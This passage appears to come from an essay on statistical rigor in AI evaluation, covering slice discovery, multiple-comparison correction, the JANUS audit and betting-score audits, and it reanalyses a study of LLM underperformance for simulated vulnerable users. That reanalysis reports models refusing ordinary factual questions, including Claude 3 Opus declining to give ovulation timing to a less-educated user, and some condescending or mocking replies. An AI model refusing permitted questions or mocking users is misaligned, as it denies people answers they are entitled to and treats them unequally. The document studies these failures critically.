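This brought the false positive rate down to between 4% and 6%, but it also reduced power. The best combination of models detected real differences in 19% to 80% of simulated trials, depending on the scenario, and in only 7% to 14% when the outcomes were noisier. Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, also recommend randomization tests for controlling false positives, and found that every test they studied had low power in small and moderate samples.

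Wolf and colleagues then searched a real trial of cigarettes with very little nicotine, using 40 characteristics of the smokers. In the comparison of an immediate switch to these cigarettes with no switch, the uncontrolled search found up to 27 characteristics that seemed to change the effect. The search found at most one, age, when the false positive rate was held to 20%, and none at 5%. In the comparison of an immediate with a gradual switch, the controlled search linked differences in the effect to two chemical markers of smoke exposure. But the average effect was 5.78 cigarettes a day, and it differed by less than one cigarette a day between smokers with fairly high and fairly low values of either marker.

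The 5% limit applies to the search as a whole. If the search returns age and weight, that is evidence that the effect varies in some way, but Wolf and colleagues give no error rate for the claim that it varies with weight.

An evaluator can do the same with a program that searches for slices, by shuffling the pass and fail marks and rerunning the entire search. The max-T test works this way for a fixed list of slices. Shuffling isn't practical when a person did the searching, because nobody can read a thousand sets of shuffled failures without being influenced by the sets they have already read.

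### Programs that search for slices

Slice Finder, the program that Chung and colleagues built for their census example, was an early attempt to automate the search while controlling its errors. It starts with slices defined by one property, such as "has a doctorate", and adds a second property only to slices it has not already flagged as problems. It gives priority to slices that are large and simple to describe. It flags a slice only if the slice has a significantly higher average loss than the rest of the data and the difference exceeds a minimum effect size, measured in standard deviations.

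Chung and colleagues could not use Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg because the number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance. They used alpha-investing, which starts with an error budget, such as 5%. Each test draws on this budget, and each significant result adds to it. This limits the ratio of expected false findings to expected total findings. Slice Finder commits its entire remaining budget to each test, on the assumption that most of the real problems will turn up early.

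This protection is incomplete because slices reach the significance test only after passing the effect-size filter on the same data. Suppose the minimum effect size is 0.4 and a slice has 50 examples. The standard error of its effect size is about 0.14, so any slice that passes the filter is at least 2.8 standard errors above zero. Its p-value is then about 0.002 or less, and it will almost certainly pass a 5% test as well. Among 1,000 slices of this size with no real difference in performance, about two would pass both the filter and the test by chance, and each would add to the budget for later tests.

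Repantis and colleagues list several later programs that search in other ways. SliceLine (2021) uses linear algebra to search large numbers of combinations quickly, and Domino (2022) groups examples by numerical representations from a neural network. Grouping by representations can find problems that no existing label describes, but someone then has to work out what the examples in a group have in common. Some newer programs use a language model to propose explanations for the errors.

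Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people interpret such slices in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 people 40 slices from two slice discovery programs, asked them to write down where an object detection model was failing, and checked these hypotheses on new images that matched the descriptions. The programs helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but people had difficulty forming correct hypotheses. Someone can find a group with a high error rate but describe it wrongly, so an evaluator who publishes a description has to test it.

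### The JANUS audit

JANUS, the procedure Repantis and colleagues used on the 160 table-lookup questions, selects which slices to report from those that other people or programs propose. The auditor must finalize the list of slices before seeing the system's errors on the examples used for the test. Any errors that inspired the list must come from other examples.

The auditor splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout. In the discovery set, JANUS calculates the gap between the failure rate inside each slice and the rate outside it. It then makes decoys by picking slices at random from the list and shuffling their labels across the examples. A decoy for "long questions" labels the same number of questions as long, but at random, so any gap it shows is due to chance.

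For any minimum gap, JANUS counts how many of the *L* real slices and how many of the *K* decoys reach it, and estimates the share of false findings:

estimated false share = (*L*/*K*) × decoys that pass / real slices that pass.

The table-lookup audit had ten slices and 200 decoys. Six of the slices had a gap of at least 25 percentage points in the discovery set. If eight of the decoys (4%) had also reached 25 points, about 0.4 of the ten real slices would be expected to pass by chance. The estimated share of false findings among the six that passed would then be 0.4/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the smallest minimum gap that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

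The slices that pass go on to the holdout. JANUS reports a slice only if its gap there is in the same direction and at least ten points, with enough examples both inside and outside the slice. It confirmed six slices:

| Slice | Gap in discovery set | Gap in holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusing rows | +44 | +34 |
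| Long chain and confusing rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and run-together formatting | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

*Gaps are in percentage points. Each half has 80 questions.*

The three largest gaps shrank in the holdout, as expected after selecting slices for their large gaps. The first five slices all involve long chains, so Repantis and colleagues treat them as one pattern. The wrong answers fit that pattern. In one case, the model had to go from a project to a vendor to a subsidiary to a renewal code, but it answered with the vendor.

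They also audited two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model answered 84 of 150 correctly, and none of seven slices passed the discovery stage. On 115 of the shorter questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, it answered 56 correctly, and none of 41 slices passed.

An ordinary search would have reported many slices. SliceLine found a LongBench slice with a 93% failure rate, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of LongBench with slightly different settings, 20 of 34 slices had a gap of at least ten points in the discovery set, but only one of the 20 exceeded the level that 95% of decoys stayed below. Its gap fell from 36 points in the discovery set to five in the holdout.

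### How reliable is JANUS?

The decoys had no advantage over standard tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six slices in the table-lookup audit and none on the benchmarks.

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that no slice had a real gap, and running each procedure on the shuffled data.

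| Audit | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini-Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini-Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

*Share of shuffled audits with at least one false finding.*

The holdout removed most of the false findings for both methods, but JANUS still produced six times as many false reports as Benjamini-Hochberg on LongBench, probably because 100 decoys are too few for 41 slices. If no decoy reaches the largest gap among the slices, the estimated false share is zero and that slice passes. When no slice truly differs, slices and decoys are interchangeable, so the largest of the 141 gaps belongs to a slice about 41/141 = 29% of the time. The measured rate was a little lower, probably because the slices overlap. With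 1,000 decoys, the rate of false reports after the holdout fell from 8.4% to 3.7%.

JANUS also misses most real gaps of ordinary size. In simulations with one real gap of ten points, it confirmed the gap 3.3% of the time with the table-lookup settings, 3.7% with the MuSiQue settings and 1.5% with the LongBench settings. For JANUS to confirm the gap 80% of the time, the gap had to be about 37 points with the first two settings and 47 with the third. On an audit like the LongBench one, JANUS is therefore more likely to report a pattern when none exists than to confirm a particular ten-point gap that does exist. Finding nothing on the two benchmarks is very weak evidence that the model has no gaps of this size.

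More data would help confirm the larger gaps, but the holdout rule requires a measured gap of at least ten points. If the true gap is exactly ten points, the measured gap will fall below ten about half the time, however many questions the holdout has. An auditor who wants to confirm ten-point gaps reliably needs a lower minimum.

The results also depend on how the examples are split. Over 200 random splits, JANUS confirmed the long-chain slice every time, but confirmed the slice combining long chains, indirect questions and confusing rows only 132 times. It found something on LongBench in six of the 200 splits. An auditor who tried several splits and reported the most interesting one would again be selecting a result after seeing the data.

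### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

A holdout protects against chance, but it can't fix a slice defined partly by the system's own answers. A study of chest X-rays may have this problem. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 images. They then searched with a simplified version of Domino for groups of images on which the model did badly.

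The program sorted about 22,000 validation images into 15 groups by combining a numerical summary of each image from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with the prediction of the model being tested. Bissoto and colleagues then assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and compared the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy on all other images, using Bonferroni's correction.

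Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, and differed significantly from the rest in 11 of them. It ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information, such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that automated discovery exposes larger gaps than conventional subgroup analysis. To test the method against known answers, they added two artificial marks to the images to mislead the model. The method correctly separated the images by which marks they had.

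The model had its lowest accuracy, 0.61, in A5, one of the 15 groups. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in that group (a sensitivity of 0.98) but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images (a specificity of 0.02). It therefore predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in A5, so its accuracy there is roughly the share of those images that showed one.

On the whole test set, the model had an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. Those figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, and that about 58% of the model's positive predictions were correct, compared with about 91% of its negative ones. A random sample of positive predictions would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.58, a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, which are almost the same as A5's figures.

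The gap in A5 will appear again in new images, because the program also uses the model's predictions to assign those images to groups. But the gap may mostly reflect that the model's positive predictions are less reliable than its negative ones, which a simple count of errors would have shown. The model was also worse at ranking the images in A5, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall. Some of that drop is expected, because images that all have high scores are harder to rank than a mixture of high and low ones.

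Bissoto and colleagues report that the model's high scores in A5 persist after they account for all the recorded factors, and they found nothing else that the images had in common. They suggest sending such cases to a specialist. This may be sensible for any prediction that is wrong about 40% of the time, whether or not anyone has discovered a hidden type of patient. Comparing A5 with other images with equally high scores would show whether the group has a problem of its own, as would forming the groups without using the predictions.

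The same caution applies to groups that consist mainly of negative predictions. Bissoto and colleagues describe A11 as such a group, and the model detected only 17% of the enlarged hearts in it. Any group made up of images that the model classifies as healthy will have a low detection rate.

Another group, A10, had a more useful explanation, because many of its images showed pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, and an accuracy measured on 200 images has a standard error of about three points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

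### Testing during the search

Experts have to read each X-ray or medical note to say whether an AI system got it right, so labelling enough cases for a separate search and test can be too expensive. An auditor who can have only 50 cases labelled will want to look at the first few results, pursue whatever looks bad and stop when the evidence seems convincing. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who recalculates the p-value after every case is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

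Their method replaces the p-value with a betting score, which statisticians call an e-process. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. Suppose the system should be right at least 85% of the time, and the auditor bets that it is right only 60% of the time. Each answer multiplies the score by its probability under the bet, divided by its probability at the required accuracy:

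wrong answer: 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67

right answer: 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the score ever reaching 20 to at most 5%, however long the auditor continues and whatever makes them stop. Five wrong answers and five right ones bring the score to about 24, which is enough to reject the claim of 85% accuracy.

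The auditor can switch to a different slice after any answer, based on everything seen so far. This works because the null hypothesis is that the system meets the required accuracy on every slice above a minimum size, such as 5% of all inputs. If that is true, the auditor can't expect to win on any of those slices. Zhou and colleagues call this hypothesis the model's null, and rejecting it means that the system fails on at least one of them.

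They also wanted a way for a system to pass. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing slices within a budget of *m* cases, and rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing in 30 cases might still find a problem in the next ten. From case *m* onwards, a second betting score tests whether the slices the auditor is choosing fail. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error rate without a correction.

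To pass, a system formally needs only evidence that the auditor chose at least one acceptable slice after the budget ran out, so an auditor that is bad at finding failing slices will pass almost any system. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing implies good performance everywhere only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing slice whenever one exists.

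Their simulations used 448 graduate-level science questions and a system that was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but worse in chemistry. Auditors who sampled evenly across known groups, or who learned where to look from 30 initial questions and then stopped learning, often passed systems that had a failing slice. An auditor that kept learning from each answer detected the problem much more often. One that knew the failing slice in advance could detect it with 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failing slice when there was none.

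The most successful betting strategy estimated the failure rate as it went along, instead of fixing it at a figure like 60%. It also spread its bets over different starting points, so that losses from before the auditor found the problem did not permanently lower the score.

They also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract information about housing, substance use and other social needs from medical notes. The system agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. When the required accuracy was 83%, 11 categories fell below it, and the learning auditor again did best. It received the text of each note and the definition of the item's category, but not the system's accuracy in any category, and it learned to concentrate on those where accuracy was low.

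Rejecting the model's null shows that some slice fails, but not which one. The score combines bets against every slice the auditor tried, and some winning bets may have been lucky ones against slices with no problem. The guarantee also requires the auditor to choose a slice and then draw a case from it at random. An auditor who handpicks the hardest cases in each slice could reject the null even if the system meets the required accuracy on every slice above the minimum size. When auditors write their own questions, Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the result as a finding about questions written that way.

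### Choosing how to confirm a slice

The main benefit of new or held-out questions is that the correction only has to cover the slices the search returns. In the earlier example, a system fails on 20% of questions in a slice and 10% of 950 others. With a Bonferroni correction for three slices, each slice needs about 185 questions for 80% power. Correcting for all 59,048 possible slices would raise this to about 775.

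A holdout has to be large because it is set aside before anyone knows which slices will matter. If a slice makes up 5% of the data, the holdout needs about 3,700 questions to contain 185 from that slice. An evaluator who writes new questions after the search can write 185 for that slice alone. New questions can also come from different writers and use different wording, which tests whether the problem extends beyond the original benchmark.

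| Method | Cost | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | New questions and labels for each slice | This slice fails, including on questions from other sources if the evaluator uses them | Some cases are rare or expensive |
| Holdout | Fewer questions for the search, and few from small slices | This slice fails on data like the original | Each reuse weakens it |
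| Betting score | Often the fewest labels | At least one slice fails | It does not confirm which slice |
| Shuffling and repeating the search | Computing time only | The search found more than chance would produce | It may not support each slice, and needs an automated search |

An auditor could combine these methods when a system is expensive to test, first using a betting score to check cheaply for a problem and then collecting new cases from the slice with the most lost bets. The auditor would have to start a new test with those cases, because the slice was chosen for its bad results.

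New questions or a holdout work only if the evaluator writes down the definition of the slice before seeing the new results, precisely enough for someone else to apply it without knowing which answers were wrong. "Long questions that mention a date" is too loose, but "questions of more than 14 words that contain a day, month or year" would do. If the gap disappears under the written definition, the evaluator may be tempted to adjust the definition until the gap returns. The adjusted definition describes a new slice, found by looking at the errors, and must be tested on new data.

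## One published claim put through the test

In 2024, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that language models answer less accurately when the user has little education, weak English or origins outside the United States. The final version of their paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026), gives results for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Newer models have replaced all three, but the paper includes enough results for a reader to redo much of the analysis.

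### The experiment

The researchers gave each model a short profile of the user, written in the first person, followed by a multiple-choice question. There were 20 profiles. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the control condition, the model saw only the question. The researchers marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused, ran the whole experiment four times, and used chi-square tests to compare accuracy under each profile with accuracy in the control.

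The 2024 version of the paper reproduces some of the profiles. "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, fishes, fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". "Alexei", from a Russian village, also fishes and fixes old cars, and writes in broken English. "Dr. Sharon Williams" is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate.

In one part of the study, the profiles came in pairs that differed only in education. These are the SciQ results:

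| Correct answers on SciQ | No profile | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's results fit the claim well. Its score was 2.4 percentage points lower for the less educated user in the American pair and 25.5 points lower in the Iranian pair. The paper calls such effects "compounded" but does not test the difference between the two drops. In a direct test, that difference is about 12 standard errors, so the compounding is real for these four profiles.

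Llama 3's results fit the claim much less well. All four profiles lowered its accuracy significantly compared with the control, but accuracy was seven points higher for the less-educated American than for the highly educated one. The claim is about differences between users, so testing it requires comparing the profiles with each other, not just with the control.

### Counting the comparisons

The paper's three accuracy tables compare 16 profiles with the control, for three models and two sets of questions, which makes 96 tests. Two charts add another 48, and the paper also runs tests on refusals and on men's and women's names. It reports no correction for the number of tests and marks results as significant if p < 0.1. If the profiles made no difference, 96 tests at that threshold would produce about ten false positives. The tables contain 46 marked results, 39 below the control and seven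 above it, so chance cannot explain most of them.

For each marked result, the paper reports only whether the p-value is below 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. This is nearly enough information to apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Thirty-three results have p < 0.01, and the threshold for rank 33 of 96 is 0.017, so all of them pass. They would still pass if the family also included the 48 tests from the charts. The eight results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 fail, because neither Holm nor Benjamini-Hochberg can flag a p-value above 0.05 when the error rate is 5%.

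Holm's procedure needs more exact p-values, which have to be recalculated from the percentages. The next table uses recalculated p-values for both procedures and counts each question once, despite the four runs.

| | Tests | Below control, as published (p < 0.1) | Below control after Benjamini-Hochberg | Below control after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 16 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
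| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 16 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 96 | 39 | 27 | 19 |

Almost all the results that survive Holm's procedure are drops by Claude or Llama 3 on the SciQ science questions. Sixteen of the 19 surviving drops involve less-educated profiles. GPT-4 lost two to three points on SciQ with six less-educated profiles, and three of those drops pass the looser procedure. One increase also passes the looser procedure. Llama 3 scored six points higher on TruthfulQA with a less-educated Iranian man's profile than with no profile.

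That increase contradicts some press coverage. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reported that accuracy fell for less-educated users from every country in all three models. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama 3 scored above its control with four of the six profiles in that comparison.

The results for users with weak English are harder to check. On SciQ, the paper reports only p < 0.1 for its general statement about non-native speakers, which is too weak to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On TruthfulQA, it reports p < 0.05 for all three models but shows the accuracies only in a chart, so a reader cannot tell whether these results would still be significant after correction.

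The published significance marks are also inconsistent. In one table, a rise of 2.9 points for Claude on TruthfulQA is marked p < 0.05. In another, a drop of 3.4 points for the same model on the same questions is marked only p < 0.1. The tests apparently did not all use the same method or the same number of runs.

### The refusals

Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users and 3.6% in the control condition. Even if each of the 1,817 questions counts only once, the gap is more than eight standard errors and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for millions of tests.

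Neither trait had much effect alone. Claude refused 3.0% of questions from less-educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, compared with 3.3% from highly educated Americans. Having both traits therefore added about 7.4 points beyond the separate effects (10.9 − 3.0 − 3.8 + 3.3). The other two models showed no similar pattern, and both refused most often when given no profile.

Refusals probably account for much of Claude's lower accuracy too, because a refused question cannot count as correct. For the five less-educated foreign profiles in the accuracy tables, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below the control across the two sets of questions. Its refusal rate for such users was about seven points above the control, so refusals could explain roughly two thirds of the drop. A model that refuses questions it could answer correctly needs a different fix from one that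 answers them wrongly.

### The same questions, asked four times

Correcting for the number of tests helps only if each p-value is right. The chi-square test treats every answer as independent, but a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Suppose a model gets 80% of the 817 questions right without a profile and 78% with one, and its answers in each condition never change between runs. One run gives a p-value of 0.32. Counting four runs as 3,268 separate answers lowers it to 0.047, although the last three runs added no information.

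The models in the study used their default settings, which make answers vary somewhat, so the repeats added some information. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report how many answers each test counted, and that number can determine whether a result is significant. Some of the profiles of men and women differed only in the name. With these, they report that Claude did worse on TruthfulQA for the women's names (p < 0.005). For the highly educated profiles, Claude averaged 77.4% for women and 79.5% for men. A chi-square test gives p = 0.06 if each profile's answer to a question counts once, and p = 0.0002 if it counts four times.

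The paper reports the same for less-educated profiles on SciQ, where the difference was only 0.8 points. Even counting all four runs gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the published figure must come from another calculation.

The chi-square test also ignores the fact that the model answered the same questions with and without the profile. This can make it too cautious. The table below shows two ways that a single run of 817 questions could turn out:

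| | Profile changes few answers | Profile changes many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 620 | 537 |
| Right only without the profile | 37 | 120 |
| Right only with the profile | 20 | 103 |
| Wrong both times | 140 | 57 |
| Accuracy without and with the profile | 80.4%, 78.3% | 80.4%, 78.3% |
| Chi-square test | p = 0.30 | p = 0.30 |
| Paired test | p = 0.02 | p = 0.25 |

The paired test here is McNemar's, which uses only the questions where the result changed. If the profile had no overall effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely. A split of 37 to 20 is fairly strong evidence against that, while a split of 120 to 103 is not.

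The published percentages could be the same in either case, so correcting the paper's p-values requires the individual answers. The researchers could easily do this by averaging each question over its four runs, then comparing the 817 averages with the profile to the 817 without it.

### How many users is one profile?

A paired test on thousands of questions would still show only how a model responds to Alexei's profile. A claim about less-educated foreigners in general requires treating the profiles, as well as the questions, as a sample, and the study has very few profiles. Its main comparison of English proficiency uses two profiles in non-native English, Alexei's and that of an astrophysicist from Mumbai.

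Profiles that represent the same kind of person can produce very different results. Llama 3 answered 67.4% of the SciQ questions correctly with one profile of a highly educated American, but 89.1% and 90.2% with two others, which the researchers adapted from a real doctoral student's biography. The researchers report no systematic differences between human-written and generated profiles, but this gap of more than 20 points is as large as almost any effect in the paper.

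Claude's SciQ results show how much uncertainty this creates. Its accuracy with the five less-educated foreign profiles was 69.3%, 79.8%, 80.1%, 84.8% and 82.8%. The second and third profiles are a man and a woman from Iran who otherwise match, and the last two are a similar pair from China, so there are effectively about three different profiles. Averaging each pair gives 69.3%, 80.0% and 83.8%. A 95% confidence interval for the average over all such profiles runs from 59% to 96%, which just includes the control's 95.6%. An interval from three values is very rough, and all three are far below the control, so I still think the drop is probably real. But its size for another user of this kind is almost unknown, and asking 10,000 more questions with the same profiles would hardly help.

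A better design would use dozens of profiles for each group. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided relying on a few profiles by drawing from a collection of 200,000. It also used McNemar's test to compare answers question by question.

Their results suggest another explanation for some of the effects, which is a mismatch between the question and the user's profile. Profiles unrelated to the question often lowered accuracy, whatever the user's education. One model refused to say who invented the hovercraft because the question seemed unrelated to the user's career as a swimmer. Claude 3 Opus would not tell a less-educated user when ovulation occurs, saying the question had nothing to do with fishing or cars. Mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Jimmy has the same hobbies as Alexei and Claude did not refuse less-educated Americans unusually often.

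### Caricatures

In the first version of their paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated profiles are caricatures and that this may exaggerate the results. Few people tell a chatbot that they have little "book learnin'". The researchers argue that the setup resembles products that store facts about users between conversations, but a stored fact such as "works as a mechanic" is a much weaker signal than Jimmy's full paragraph.

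The caricatures also make Claude's tone hard to interpret. When the researchers read the refusals, they judged 43.7% of Claude's responses to less-educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. In one, Claude wrote that "this ol' boy's expertise" lay in car repair and whittling. That may be mockery, but it also reads as though Claude was answering as Jimmy. A user would find either insulting, but the causes are different. Akpinar and colleagues also found other models answering as the user, though only in 35 of the 2,000 cases they examined.

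### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original profiles on models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have tested related claims, with mixed results.

Akpinar and colleagues included two models from 2025, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. An unrelated profile cut the older Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on biomedical questions from 40% to 18%, but cut DeepSeek-R1's only from 45% to 42%. They also tested three Claude models on five sets of questions with profiles suggesting a low reading level. Accuracy was significantly below the no-profile level in three of the 15 combinations, including one of the five for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the three models.

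Haq and Saldías (2026) designed a follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics*, to separate what users say about themselves from how they write. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 sentence openings to complete, on topics such as race and religion. Refusals increased when the user claimed to be Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was instead written in African American or Singaporean English. If the same holds for education, stated profiles would overestimate how often a model refuses real users, who rarely describe themselves. But each dialect appeared in only one version of the instruction, so this study also has very few simulated users.

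Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the largest test of how weak English affects responses, using 34 open-weight models, in *Lost in Translation*. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, and rated each translation from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. A one-point improvement on one of these scales was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 0.21-point improvement. They adjusted their p-values for the false discovery rate, at least in the analysis by type of task.

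Part of the effect may come from lost information. A translation with a low content rating is vague by design, and a vague request will get a less suitable response from anyone. In comparisons between requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

For speech, *RedVox* (2026) found significantly worse safety results for non-native English speakers in six of eight models, but the effects were negligible in most of them.

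### When the judges disagree

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but open-ended answers usually need a judge, often another language model, and the judge's errors can create or hide a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of the time for both fluent and less fluent users, and the judge detects 80% of those failures. If the judge also wrongly marks as failures 10% of the good answers to fluent users and 20% of the good answers to less fluent users, the measured failure rates will be 24% and 32%. More data would make this false gap more statistically significant.

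In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of judge model matters. They generated questions from simulated mental health patients, varying gender, race and writing style, and collected about 29,000 answers from three models. Three small models, one of which had also written some of the answers, judged whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or getting a test or referral.

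The judges hardly agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The average kappa was 0.118. Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. Two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about tests and referrals, but their kappa was zero because both said "no" to nearly everything and disagreed on the exceptions.

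The choice of judge could reverse a conclusion. By OLMo's judgments, one model more often advised patients to visit a clinic when they wrote with few details than when they wrote with many. By Qwen's judgments of the same answers, it did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, only some pairs of answering and judging models gave significant differences by style, gender or race. In the detailed results on treatment advice, no pair gave a significant difference by gender or race.

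These judges had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and larger ones can do much better. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, and their kappas with a human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. But a judge that agrees well with humans on one task may not on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human experts when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and found that every judge's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by at least 33 percentage points.

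The accuracy results of Poole-Dayan and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they were scored against an answer key. Their condescension figure does not avoid it, and they report no measure of agreement between raters. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens used a model to score responses, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with human ratings. An evaluator should check such a model's agreement with human raters within each group before trusting a group difference in its scores.

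### What a report could say

A report on the original claim could put its parts into three categories:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus refused the less-educated foreign profiles more often | Established | More than eight standard errors |
| Claude 3 Opus got fewer science questions right with those profiles | Established | All five drops survive Holm's correction |
| Llama 3 did worse on science questions because of low education | Suggested | Some highly educated profiles caused equally large drops |
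| GPT-4 did slightly worse on science questions with less-educated profiles | Suggested | Three of six drops survive the looser correction, but the matched pairs show no clear effect |
| Weak English lowers accuracy | Suggested | Two profiles, and few exact figures |
| Foreign origin alone lowers accuracy | Suggested for Iran with Claude 3 Opus | Highly educated Chinese profiles did as well as the control or better |
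| Claude 3 Opus did worse with women's names | Suggested | The result depends on how the test counts repeated runs |
| Real users with little education or weak English get less accurate answers | Not tested | Every user was simulated |
| Current models treat these profiles in the same way | Not tested | No rerun on them |

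## Whether action should wait for a significant test

The study of user profiles established two claims about Claude 3 Opus and left several others plausible but unproven. A company running one of the models studied would still have to decide what to do about the unproven claims. Waiting for a significant test is also a decision, because it keeps users on the existing system in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

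Engineers who retrain a system to close a gap that was due to chance have less time for real gaps. The repair can also do harm. Suppose an X-ray model seems to miss more disease in women, so a hospital lowers the score at which it sends women for further scans. If the gap was due to chance, the original cut-off was right, and more healthy women will now have scans they don't need. The FDA did real damage when it acted on a doubtful subgroup result and approved aspirin after mini-strokes for men only.

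False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next report. A team that investigates ten reports and finds no problem in five of them may not investigate the eleventh.

Xi and colleagues add that separating the test from the choice of treatment helps stop exploratory searches from turning into advice about individual patients. A fixed threshold also leaves less to dispute, because if a developer and a critic agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, neither can change the definition after seeing the results.

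### What a test leaves out

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that hypothesis tests are a poor way to choose treatments. By convention, doctors keep the existing treatment when a test is not significant. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates three objections. The usual error rates are arbitrary, because nothing in the theory justifies accepting a 10–20% chance of missing a better treatment but only a 5% chance of adopting one that is no better. A test also does not account for how much patients lose when its result is wrong. Finally, it compares only two options, while doctors often have several.

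Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, applied this criticism to an early trial of the antiviral drugs lopinavir and ritonavir. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a death rate 17.3 percentage points lower on the drugs to one 5.7 points higher. The trial's investigators concluded that the drugs had no benefit, and US guidelines recommended against using them outside trials.

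To judge a decision rule, Manski and Tetenov multiply the probability of a wrong choice by the harm it does:

expected loss = probability of choosing the worse treatment × difference in death rates.

They compare the usual test with the empirical success rule, which simply picks whichever treatment had the better result.

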